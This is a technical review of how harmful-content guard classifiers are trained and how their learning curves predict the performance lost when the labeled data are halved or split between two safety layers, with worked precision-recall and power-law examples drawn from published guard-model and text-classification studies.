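# Learning curves for fine-tuned harmful-content classifiers and the cost of halving their data

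## Harmful-content classifiers, learning curves and split training data

A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a chatbot's prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Software around the chatbot then uses the label to block the text, let it pass or send it for review. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes most production systems as having two guards, one that checks requests and one that checks answers. Each safeguard is a layer, and a second layer is useful only if it catches some of what the first one misses. To encourage this, a developer can divide the labeled data into two halves that share no examples (a disjoint split) and train one classifier on each, but each classifier then learns from half as many examples.

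### How developers make a guard model

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) clearly describes the usual method. The researchers, who worked at Meta, started with Llama 2 7B, a language model already pretrained to predict general text. They took opening prompts from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected and used another Llama model to write responses, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally attacks AI systems to find their faults, then labeled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category of harm. The researchers used three quarters of the examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, and kept the rest for testing. Fine-tuning took only 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

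The resulting model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of "unsafe" serves as a score. The deployer picks a threshold and flags everything above it. In *Shieldstral* (2026), Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and flag at 0.5. Lenin and colleagues score a response after every token and stop it once one token scores 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score 0.70.

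Pretraining explains why a classifier can perform well after fine-tuning on a few thousand labels. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Aegis2.0* that a pretrained model can already recognize a hazard from its topic, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the nuances that make a particular prompt or response harmful.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 prompts, of which 710 are harmful. These counts are invented, but the 7.1% share of harmful prompts matches what *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports for real prompts to a public chatbot demo.

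| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 568 | 142 | 710 |
| Harmless | 186 | 9,104 | 9,290 |
| Total | 754 | 9,246 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 568 of 710, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 568 of 754, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the guard flags, 186 of 9,290, or 2%. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, also reports the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall.

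Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful, the same guard, with 80% recall and a 2% FPR, catches 8 of them and raises about 200 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 4%. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision would be 98%. Precision figures from balanced test sets are therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic unless they are recalculated for the live base rate.

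The table's 78% is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. F1 is the most common headline number for guard models, but it doesn't show whether a system's errors are mostly missed content or false alarms. On the human-labeled part of their test set, Lin and colleagues measured 84.3% precision and 11.7% recall for OpenAI's moderation service. HateBERT, an older hate-speech classifier, had 6.3% precision and 77.3% recall. Both F1 scores are poor, at 20.6% and 11.6%, but OpenAI's service missed about 88% of the harmful content, while about 94% of HateBERT's flags were false alarms.

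AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. An evaluator plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the base rate. Inan and colleagues reported 0.945 for Llama Guard on their own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Part of that gap comes from the base rate, since about half of their own prompts were unsafe, a higher share than in ToxicChat. Unfamiliar content and a different definition of harm may also contribute. AUPRC also averages over thresholds that no deployer would choose, including ones that produce far too many false alarms.

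### Why give two layers different data?

A second guard with the same 80% recall as the one in the table adds nothing if both miss the same 142 harmful prompts. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of those prompts and only 28 get through. Real pairs presumably fall between these two cases, and there are good reasons to expect shared training data to make their misses overlap more.

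Labels are one reason. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on GPT-4 to label and filter WildGuardMix, a large public dataset. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 matched human votes on 92% of the labels for prompt harm but only 82% for response harm. Any guard trained on these labels will pick up some of the errors. Reuse of the dataset is common. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its guard model, from May 2026, takes its training examples from WildGuardMix, with finer categories added by GPT-4.1. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) pooled four public sources into 127,544 examples, of which 86,759 (68%) came from WildGuardMix. Guards bought from different vendors may therefore share training data.

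A classifier can also learn a shortcut from the makeup of its training data. Lenin and colleagues built their output guard from the same written policies and pool of prompts as their earlier input guard. In the first version of the training data, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. It largely learned to do this, which made it much like a second input guard. When given pairs in which one prompt had a safe and an unsafe response, it handled only 13.9% correctly. The developers had to add 106,043 specially constructed responses to correct the problem.

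A disjoint split would not have solved this problem. If Lenin and colleagues had split their first dataset in two at random, nearly all the unsafe responses in each half would still have been harmful from the first token. A random split also leaves systematic errors in GPT-4's labels and gaps in coverage in both halves. Ghosh and colleagues found that WildGuardMix has little material on suicide and self-harm or on the sexual abuse of children, and each half would have only about half as much. A random split can separate errors that depend on particular examples, such as an isolated wrong label or a phrasing that appears only once. How much of the overlap comes from such errors is an empirical question.

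As another invented example, suppose two classifiers trained on all the data each miss 20% of harmful prompts, and the second misses 70% of the prompts the first misses. Together they miss 14%. If splitting the data in half between them raises each one's miss rate to 23%, the split lowers the combined miss rate only if the second classifier misses less than about 61% of the prompts the first misses. If halving the data raised the individual miss rates by less, the required improvement would be smaller.

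If either of two guards can block a prompt and each has a 2% false positive rate (FPR), together they block 2% of harmless traffic when their mistakes are identical and almost 4% when their mistakes are independent. Making the guards more different can therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms. To hold the combined FPR steady, a developer has to set stricter thresholds for blocking, and recall at those thresholds may respond differently to a loss of data.

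Some developers already divide their data for other purposes. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, split its training set into two disjoint halves, trained models on each and used them to correct the labels of the other half (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It then recombined the halves for the final guard. Liu and colleagues trained several models on different subsets to find a wider range of difficult examples, and their final guard did better with those examples than with the ones a single model had found. This is some evidence that models trained on different subsets struggle with different inputs, but it doesn't measure how many misses two deployed layers would share.

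### Learning curves and the cost of halving

A learning curve shows how a classifier's test performance changes with the number of training examples, *n*. Researchers draw one by training the same base model on random subsets of increasing size and testing each version on the same held-out examples. The curve usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Researchers often describe it with a power law, in which each doubling of the data shrinks the gap between the error and a floor by a constant factor. The cost of halving is the change in a stated metric when the training set shrinks from *n* to *n*/2 examples.

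In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on parts of WildGuardMix to write a short chain of reasoning before its verdict. Its average F1 across several safety benchmarks was 0.828 with 500 training examples, 0.842 with 5,000, and 0.841 with the full training set. Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 2,500 examples. Cutting the full set to 5,000 examples means halving it more than four times, and average F1 did not fall.

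These results do not establish that halving the training data is harmless. The guards learned from reasoning written by a much larger model, which puts more information into each example than a bare label does, and average F1 is a crude measure for the reasons above. A small drop in recall can also mean a large relative rise in misses. If recall falls from 90% to 88%, the share of harmful items missed rises from 10% to 12%, so a fifth more get through.

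A fair comparison must also keep the mix of labels constant. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its guard more permissive, changing some borderline items from unsafe to safe. If one half of a split contains more safe examples, the guard trained on it may lose recall and gain precision for that reason alone. Comparing recall at a fixed FPR, with the threshold reset for each classifier, removes much of this effect.

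*n* also doesn't mean much across datasets. Lin and colleagues trained one version of a small language model on ToxicChat and another on a combination of six other toxicity datasets, then tested both on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 72.1, and the other had 42.7. Examples that resemble the traffic being classified help more than examples that don't, so a learning curve is only informative about adding or removing data of the same kind.

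### How large the labeled datasets are

The largest of the public and documented datasets for guard models is several thousand times the size of the smallest. The counts below are for whole datasets, including any test examples the developers released as part of the set.

| Dataset | Introduced by | Labeled examples | Harmful examples | Source of labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Llama Guard's original set | Inan and colleagues, 2023 | 13,997 | 6,769 prompts; 7,447 responses | Meta's red team |
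| ToxicChat | Lin and colleagues, 2023 | 10,166 | about 722 (7.10%) | Four researchers, after an automatic filter set aside likely harmless prompts |
| WildGuardMix | Rao and colleagues, 2024 | 92,058 (86,759 for training) | at least 45,916 training items with a harmful prompt | Mostly GPT-4 for training; human annotators for testing |
| Aegis 2.0 | Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | 34,248 | 15,012 of the 29,048 with human labels | Twelve annotators; three language models for many response labels |
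| Qwen3Guard's set | the Qwen Team, 2025 | over 1.19 million | not given | People, and Qwen models voting |
| Shieldstral's set | Calvi and colleagues, 2026 | about 54.1 million | not given | Labels of the source datasets, checked by a language model, plus generated examples |

The smaller sets are still in use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) describes three versions of one guard, each trained on a different dataset: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix or ToxicChat. Recent guards with their own data tend to have larger training sets. The English training data for HaloGuard 2.0, for example, contain 584,575 responses, 198,003 of them unsafe.

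For many purposes, the number of harmful examples matters more than the total number of examples. ToxicChat reserves half of its data for testing, which leaves roughly 360 toxic prompts for training, so two layers trained on disjoint halves would get about 180 each. Individual categories can have even fewer examples. Llama Guard's original set has 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm. After the test portion is removed, a split would leave each classifier around 33, and an overall F1 score could easily hide a change in recall on that subject.

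At the other end of the table, the counts overstate the amount of distinct material. Calvi and colleagues pair the same text with several questions and duplicate positive examples with new wording, and their 54.1 million samples include 4.5 million with images. The Qwen Team translated its examples into 15 additional languages. WildGuardMix has 17,821 prompts that each appear twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. If a developer shuffled its items and cut the list in half, about half of those prompts would appear on both sides. A split meant to separate two layers has to keep every variant of a prompt on the same side, and *n* should then count groups of related examples as well as rows.

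A developer who halves a training set might be going from 5,000 prompts to 2,500, or from a million examples to half a million. They might care about average F1, or about recall at a very low false-positive rate. The question for each classifier is therefore how much it loses at *n*/2, by which metric, and at which *n*.

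## Theory: what a power law predicts when the data are halved

With a formula for the learning curve, a developer can calculate what a classifier loses at *n*/2. The usual choice is a power law with a floor:

E(n) = E_inf + a·n^(−α)

E(n) is the test error after training on *n* examples, and can be any error rate, such as the share of harmful prompts that a classifier misses. E_inf is the floor, the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developer adds. The rest, a·n^(−α), is the reducible error. The constant *a* sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as *n* grows.

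### The cost of one halving

Replacing *n* with *n*/2 gives

E(n/2) = E_inf + a·(n/2)^(−α) = E_inf + 2^α · a·n^(−α)

Halving the data therefore leaves the floor alone and multiplies the reducible error by 2^α. Subtracting E(n) gives the cost of halving:

E(n/2) − E(n) = (2^α − 1) · a·n^(−α)

Halving the data raises reducible error by a percentage that depends only on α. With α = 0.35 the increase is 27%, whether the developer goes from 5,000 examples to 2,500 or from a million to half a million. In percentage points the increase is smaller for the larger dataset, because it starts with less reducible error. If the developer divides the data among *k* classifiers, each gets *n*/*k* examples and its reducible error is multiplied by k^α.

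| Exponent α | Rise in reducible error, 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | Data needed to cut reducible error in half |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.07 | 5% | 8% | 10% | about 20,000 times as much |
| 0.2 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 32 times |
| 0.35 | 27% | 47% | 62% | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 73% | 100% | 4 times |
| 1 | 100% | 200% | 300% | twice |

When α is small, halving the data does little harm, but only because extra data help little, as the last column shows.

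Suppose a guard misses 16% of harmful prompts at a 2% false-positive rate, with a floor of 10% and α = 0.35. Halving the data raises the reducible error from 6 percentage points to about 7.6, so the guard now misses 17.6% and its recall falls from 84% to 82.4%. If 7.1% of prompts are harmful and the developer resets the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 2%, precision falls only from 76.2% to 75.9%, because there are slightly fewer correct flags and the same number of false alarms.

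The floor matters as much as the exponent. With the same 16% miss rate but no floor, halving the data would raise the miss rate to 20.4%, an increase more than two and a half times as large. A developer who knows α but not the floor can't predict how much splitting the data will raise the miss rate.

When the error floor is high, splitting the data adds little error, but it also has limited benefit. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) start from the standard decomposition of squared error into bias, noise and variance. Bias comes from what the model cannot represent, noise from inputs that have no single correct label, and variance from the particular examples in the training set. Only variance shrinks with *n*, so bias and noise make up the floor. Two guards built on the same base model would share most of that floor, whichever half of the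 data each was trained on. If nearly all of a guard's misses come from the floor, its developer can split the data with almost no increase in misses, but should expect the two resulting guards to miss mostly the same prompts.

### Measuring the cost without the formula

Halving a training set of *n* examples reduces performance by the amount gained in the last doubling, from *n*/2 to *n*. A developer can measure this difference by training one classifier on all the data and another on a random half, then testing both on the same held-out examples. This works for a learning curve of any shape. Training a classifier on each half gives two estimates, and a developer who splits the data would train both of those classifiers anyway.

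Measuring the miss rate at a third training-set size gives the exponent α. Under a power law, each doubling of the data lowers the miss rate by 2^α times as much as the next doubling does. In the example above, going from *n*/4 to *n*/2 lowers the miss rate by 2.1 points, and going from *n*/2 to *n* lowers it by 1.65. The ratio is 1.27, or 2^0.35, so α is 0.35.

These differences are small compared with the noise. On a test set with 1,000 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 16% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 1.65-point increase from halving the data is not much larger than the uncertainty in one measurement. Comparing the classifiers prompt by prompt reduces this uncertainty somewhat. The choice of training examples adds more noise, and *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) shows for a simple model that this noise grows relative to the error as *n* increases. A smooth curve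 requires averaging over many training runs.

Hoiem and colleagues ran into a related problem with image classifiers. They resampled measurements at four training sizes and refitted the curve 100 times. The estimated floor varied widely between fits, because a lower floor with a smaller exponent can match the same points about as well as a higher floor with a larger one. The error at a given size and the local slope of the curve were much more stable. Hoiem and colleagues therefore summarize a curve by its error at the full size *N* and by a slope they call data-reliance, β. When the training set changes by a factor *d*, they predict

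E(d·N) ≈ E(N) + (1/√d − 1)·β

For *d* = 1/2, error rises by about 0.41β. Under a power law, β equals 2α times the reducible error. In the running example β is 4.2 points, so the shortcut gives a rise of 1.7 points, compared with the exact value of 1.65. A developer who can't estimate the error floor precisely can therefore still predict the effect of one halving fairly well. Predictions for splitting the data into four or eight parts are less reliable, because they depend on the curve's shape further from *N*.

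### Where the exponents come from

The classical values of the exponent α are 1/2 and 1. An estimate of a coin's probability of heads from *n* flips is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the error measure grows in proportion to that gap, α is 1/2. If the error measure is smooth and has its minimum at the true value, it grows with the square of the gap, and α is 1. Hutter points out that the same reasoning covers almost any model with a fixed number of parameters and more data than parameters. It may not cover modern neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples.

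Learning theory also derives these exponents as worst-case guarantees. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, caution against reading a curve's shape from such a guarantee. The worst-case problem can differ at each *n*, so the curve for a developer's single problem has to lie below the bound but need not share its shape.

In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories published an early test on real classifiers in *Learning Curves*. They wanted to predict a network's error without training it on all the data. They assumed that as the training set grows, test error falls and training error rises toward the same floor at the same rate. The average of the two errors then estimates the floor, and their difference, plotted on logarithmic axes, is a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. From a few smaller training runs, they predicted that a new network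 for handwritten digits would make less than half as many errors as an older one when both were trained on the full 60,000 examples. The full training took about three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

The theory behind this method puts α between 1/2 and 1. Cortes and colleagues also found that harder tasks had both a higher floor and a smaller exponent, which the theory did not explain. Both would make the increase in error from halving the data a smaller share of total error. Their method of finding the floor is unlikely to work for guard models, because a large model can memorize a small fine-tuning set, and its training error then drops toward zero instead of rising to the floor.

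Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves on a much larger scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of processor time. They shuffled each dataset and took subsets that roughly doubled in size, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. At each size they searched for the model that did best on a fixed validation set. Most of the exponents fell between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the classical values. The last column below gives 2^α for their exponents.

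| Task and metric | Exponent α | Predicted rise in error after halving |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicting the next word (cross-entropy) | 0.066 | 5% |
| Predicting the next character (cross-entropy) | 0.094 | 7% |
| German-to-English translation (error per token) | 0.128 | 9% |
| Speech recognition (error per character) | 0.299 | 23% |
| Image classification (first guess wrong) | 0.309 | 24% |
| Image classification (first five guesses all wrong) | 0.488 | 40% |

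The two image rows come from the same experiment and differ only in how the researchers scored the predictions. The exponent therefore depends on the metric as well as the task, so a guard's F1, its recall at a 2% false-positive rate and its recall at a 0.1% rate may each have a different exponent. Changing the network's architecture mostly moved the curve up or down and left the exponent unchanged.

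These exponents also depend on the model growing with the data. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size of a translation model fixed, the curve fitted a power law with a floor, and the exponents rose to 0.30 and 0.36. Fine-tuning the same base model on all the data or on half of it is closer to this fixed-size case. Viering and Loog report that the fits by Hoiem and colleagues, which also allow a floor, gave exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Applying an exponent from a fit without a floor to only the error above a floor would be a mistake.

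Hutter offers an explanation for the small exponents. His toy classifier memorizes every item it has seen and errs only on new ones. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and many others are rare. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+s)), the error falls with an exponent of s/(1+s), which is always below 1 and can be very small. For *s* = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, and halving the data raises the error by about 7%.

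The toy model exaggerates the loss because real classifiers generalize, but it shows which content the loss would affect. If a type of harmful request appears three times, on average, in a training set of size *n*, a random sample of that size has about a 5% chance of containing none, and a sample half as large has about a 22% chance. For a type that appears 20 times on average, both chances are negligible. The loss from halving therefore comes mostly from content so rare that the full dataset has only a few examples of it, and a test set may have too few examples of it to measure the loss.

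### What pretraining changes

Hestness and colleagues trained their models from scratch. A guard's pretrained base model may already have learned some of what is missing from a smaller labeled set.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), then at OpenAI, found a way to measure this. They pretrained language models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on Python code and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the amount of additional Python that a model trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss as the pretrained one. Their measurements fitted the formula

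D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. This α describes how transferred data grow with fine-tuning data, so it isn't the exponent of a learning curve.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives about 142 million characters of transferred data. With 150,000 characters of Python it gives about 126 million. The developer has thrown away half of the fine-tuning data, but the total effective data have fallen by only 12%. (The measured curve for this model puts the first figure nearer 300 million, so the fit is loose at individual points. The 12% depends almost entirely on the exponent.)

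Hernandez and colleagues suggest converting effective data to error by putting D_T into a learning curve for models trained from scratch. When lack of data is the main limit on performance, the two exponents multiply. If the error of a model trained from scratch fell with an exponent of 0.35, the pretrained model's would fall with an exponent of 0.18 × 0.35, or 0.063, and halving the data would add about 4% to the reducible error instead of 27%. The two exponents come from different tasks, so this only illustrates how much pretraining could reduce the effect of halving.

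The discount also depends on how close the pretraining data are to the task. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096, and halving the Python would cut the transferred data by only 6%. By analogy, a guard for familiar kinds of harm, which the base model's pretraining data cover at length, should lose less when its labels are halved than one for a company's own unusual definitions.

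The 12% may not apply directly to guard models. Hernandez and colleagues measured next-token loss on Python, and they say it is unclear whether the result extends to supervised training, which is how developers usually fine-tune guards. The formula also holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce, which they define as at most 10% of what a model would need to reach 99% of its best possible performance. As the developer's own data become large next to the transferred data, halving them removes closer to half of the total.

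Later work describes the effect of pretraining differently. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the error of a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a power law in the amount of fine-tuning data, plus a floor. More pretraining shrinks the power law's multiplier but leaves its exponent unchanged, so halving the data would raise a smaller reducible error by the same percentage. For image classifiers, Hoiem and colleagues found that pretraining greatly reduced data-reliance, and *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of fine-tuning data had a modest effect compared with the amount of pretraining data and the size of the model. These results suggest that halving the data adds fewer percentage points of error after more pretraining. It remains unclear whether pretraining also lowers the exponent, which matters when extrapolating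 from one dataset size to another.

### Where the power law fails

Even in favorable cases, a power law covers only the middle of the curve. Hestness and colleagues describe a small-data region before it, where a model does little better than guessing, and a region after it, where error has reached a floor that more data cannot lower. Their image classifiers were close to guessing with fewer than about 25 images per class. They did not reach the floor on any real task. Halving the data barely changes the error in either outer region, because the classifier has learned very little in the first and has more data than it needs in the second. Near the lower edge of the power-law region, halving can push a working classifier back toward guessing, and the power law would greatly underestimate the increase in error.

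Some learning curves fall exponentially, as in Hutter's toy model when the items to memorize are limited in number and equally common. Halving the data then replaces the error with its square root, so an error of 1% becomes 10%. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential curve fit best 64 times and a power law with a floor only 13 times. They consider power laws only a good candidate for deep networks, because many of the studies that report them compared them with no other formula.

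Other curves have plateaus, sudden drops or stretches where more data make the classifier worse. Viering and Loog collect examples of each, and *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) also covers such curves. In one of Viering and Loog's constructions, the input has 99 noise features and one faint feature that reveals the label, and a linear classifier's error changes abruptly at 100 examples. Halving the data from 150 examples to 75 would cross that point, unlike halving from 400 to 200.

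In peaking, the error falls, rises to a maximum and then falls again as the training set grows. For simple linear classifiers, the maximum comes where the number of examples is close to the number of input features. A developer with a dataset of that size would improve the classifier by discarding half of the data. Suitable regularization, which penalizes extreme parameter values, can remove the peak.

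Dipping is more worrying in principle, because once the error starts to rise, it never recovers. It requires a model that cannot represent the correct rule and a training objective that differs from the metric. Guards usually meet the second condition, since developers train them to predict a label and then judge them by F1 or by recall at a chosen threshold. The first condition seems less likely to hold, because large language models are so flexible.

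In the survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), Mohr and van Rijn considered such curves exceptions that appear mainly in deep learning. For *LCDB 1.1* (2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering trained about two dozen standard algorithms on 72 curated datasets, with eight training sizes per doubling and 25 repetitions of each. About 14% of the curves either rose significantly somewhere or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. Power-law fits were much worse on these curves, and their typical squared error was more than ten times as large on curves that rose as on those that did not.

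The rate ranged from 2% for gradient-boosted trees and 5% for logistic regression to 28% for small neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. The data were tables of numbers and categories, and none of the algorithms was a pretrained language model, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a guard's curve would have the same problems. The neural network results are still useful, because much of the trouble came from the training setup. Putting the input features on a common scale largely fixed it, and Yan and colleagues traced several of the peaks to an interaction between the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the size of the training set.

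Fine-tuning has the same weakness. With the same batch size, one pass through half of Llama Guard's data would take about 250 steps instead of 500, so the classifier would get less training as well as fewer examples. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that on their smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise. Hestness and colleagues had to adjust model sizes, and often batch sizes and learning rates, to keep their results on the power law. A developer who retrains on half of the data without adjusting the training settings may therefore measure a drop in performance that is partly due to those settings.

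## Learning-curve experiments on general text classification

Researchers have measured how halving the training data affects the performance of many ordinary text classifiers. Most of these sort tweets, reviews or news stories, and most are smaller than current guard models.

### Hate speech before large guard models

Among older classifiers, those for hate speech on social media are the most similar to guard models. *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of labeled tweets, of 15,216 and 22,304 items. A simple baseline, logistic regression on word counts and other features of each tweet, reached a macro-F1 of almost 70% with a tenth of the training tweets and 75.8% with all of them. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, including the harmless one. Cutting the data to a tenth amounts to about 3.3 halvings,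 so each halving lowered the score by a little under 2 points on average. The paper's own neural network was less stable, with scores that varied widely over ten repetitions even with 80% of the training tweets. Two such networks trained on separate halves of the data could therefore differ a good deal in quality by chance.

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on samples of 12 sizes, from 10 to 2,000 tweets, with ten random samples at each size. They had first trained some of the models on 20,000 English posts labeled for hate speech.

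Averaged over the five languages and five kinds of model, cutting the training data from 2,000 tweets to 1,000 lowered macro-F1 by about 1 point, and cutting it from 200 to 100 lowered it by 5. In the cut from 200 to 100, the models without English training lost about 9 points and the others only 2.5, while in the cut from 2,000 the two groups lost about the same. A developer who splits a very small dataset between two classifiers could limit the loss by first training both on a large related dataset, but they would then share that dataset and perhaps its errors.

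The averages don't show some abrupt changes. One multilingual model scored 0.69 in Arabic with 200 tweets and 0.49 with 100. In Hindi, the same model stayed at 0.47 from 10 tweets to 300, which is what a classifier that never flags anything would score. Halving 200 Hindi tweets didn't lower its score because it had learned nothing from them. About one Hindi tweet in eight was hateful, so even 300 tweets contained only about 37 hateful examples.

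Macro-F1 can also understate a loss on hateful tweets. If the F1 for harmless tweets stays the same, a 1-point drop in macro-F1 means a 2-point drop in the F1 for hateful ones.

Röttger and colleagues summarized each curve with a straight line, plotting macro-F1 against the logarithm of *n*. Such a line implies the same gain for every doubling. For the Spanish-only model, it predicts that halving the data lowers macro-F1 by 5.5 points at any size, but the measured drop from halving 2,000 tweets was 1 point. The line still explains 92% of the variation in that model's scores, because ten of the 12 sample sizes are 500 tweets or fewer, where the curve is steep. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence about the effect of halving the largest sample.

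### Reviews, news and other text

In *Predicting Fine-tuned Performance on Larger Datasets Before Creating Them*, Kuramoto and Suzuki (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on four sets of customer reviews, using up to 100,000 examples and averaging five runs at each size. When the model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, halving the training set from 10,000 reviews to 5,000 lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Going from 100,000 drug reviews to 50,000 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on a task with ten possible ratings.

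The effects of halving the data look more similar when measured as relative increases in errors. Halving increased errors by 14% on the movie reviews, 9% on the drug reviews and 7% on a set of 2,000 lodging reviews. The drug-review curve also shows that accuracy can keep rising as an already large dataset grows. Accuracy rose about as much from 50,000 to 100,000 examples as it had from 10,000 to 50,000.

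How quickly a curve flattens depends heavily on the task. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, trained a linear classifier without pretraining on news topics in 16 languages and tweet sentiment in 12, nearly all spoken in Africa. They fitted a power law with a ceiling to each curve. According to these fits, the median language needed 575 labels to reach 95% of its full-data score for news but about 2,300 for sentiment. In the three languages with the most sentiment data, each halving between the full set and 400 tweets lowered macro-F1 by 2.6 to 4.4 points on average.

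The number of labels per item may matter too. *Deep literature reviews* (2025), a study of migration research, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reports over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions with fewer than 3,000 examples. One question that allowed several labels at once needed more than 5,000 examples, and accuracy on another stayed low at every training-set size. By analogy, a guard that must also name the category of harm would probably lose more from a split of its training data than one that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

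Some learning curves flatten by the halfway point. In *SeaAlert* (2026), classifiers for maritime distress messages made most of their gains with about half of the training set. But the messages were synthetic, so the second half may have repeated much of the first. A harmful-content classifier trained on synthetic examples could flatten early for the same reason.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026) suggests that current language models need few labels. It covers 13 classification setups from earlier papers and measures the gap between Jev, a model working from a prompt alone, and each paper's own method, which used the full training data. With 500 training labels and a separate validation set, a fine-tuned Qwen model closed a median of 97% of that gap, while an encoder, the same type of model as BERT, closed 59%. On a subset of five test sets, three of them about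 toxic or hateful text, the Qwen model's median was 100%. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how much the Qwen model would gain from the rest of the data.

### Fine-tuning data and model size together

The Qwen result used LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. Their models had 1 to 16 billion parameters, and the tasks were translation and summarization, with up to 25 million examples. They fitted a joint law for the loss, which can be written as

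L(n, N) = E_inf + A · N^(−γ) · n^(−α)

where *N* is the number of parameters and γ sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows. The exponent α was 0.087 to 0.15 for full fine-tuning and 0.025 to 0.081 for LoRA. Halving the data would therefore raise the reducible loss by 6% to 11% with full fine-tuning and by 2% to 6% with LoRA.

Because the two terms multiply, halving the data raises the loss less for a larger model. For English-to-German translation with full fine-tuning, γ was 0.52, so a model eight times as large has about a third of the reducible loss, and its loss rises about a third as much when the data are halved. Under the law, a model would need to be 2^(α/γ) times as large to make up for losing half of the data, which means 22% to 33% more parameters with full fine-tuning and 6% to 21% more with LoRA.

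These figures depend on the law's multiplicative form. Zhang and colleagues also tried a law that adds the two terms, under which a larger model would not reduce the performance lost by halving the data. It predicted held-out results only slightly less accurately on average. They also caution that the multiplicative law may not extend beyond the text-generation tasks they tested.

At smaller sizes the curve can have a different shape. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarization and instruction following, doubling the data from 200 examples to about 1.6 million. The loss fell slowly at first and only later settled into a power law. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases. A power law with a floor can't reproduce the slow start, because on logarithmic axes it is steepest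 at the beginning. Lin, Huang and colleagues proposed

L(n) = B / (D_l + n^α) + E_inf

where D_l represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. Their formula has as many adjustable parameters as the one it replaced, and its average fitting error was 0.007 instead of 0.036.

Under this formula, halving the data does little harm while n^α is far below D_l, because the model's performance then comes mostly from pretraining. The harm is greatest when the two are about equal, and shrinks as n grows further. So a developer who sees little change after halving a few hundred examples could still see a larger drop in performance from halving several thousand.

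The table lists the drop in performance per halving of the training data implied by these studies' results. Where a study compared dataset sizes that differed by more than a factor of two, the figure is the average drop per halving.

| Study and task | Classifier or model | Training examples | Cost of halving |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rizoiu and colleagues, hate speech | Logistic regression | all to a tenth | just under 2 points of macro-F1 |
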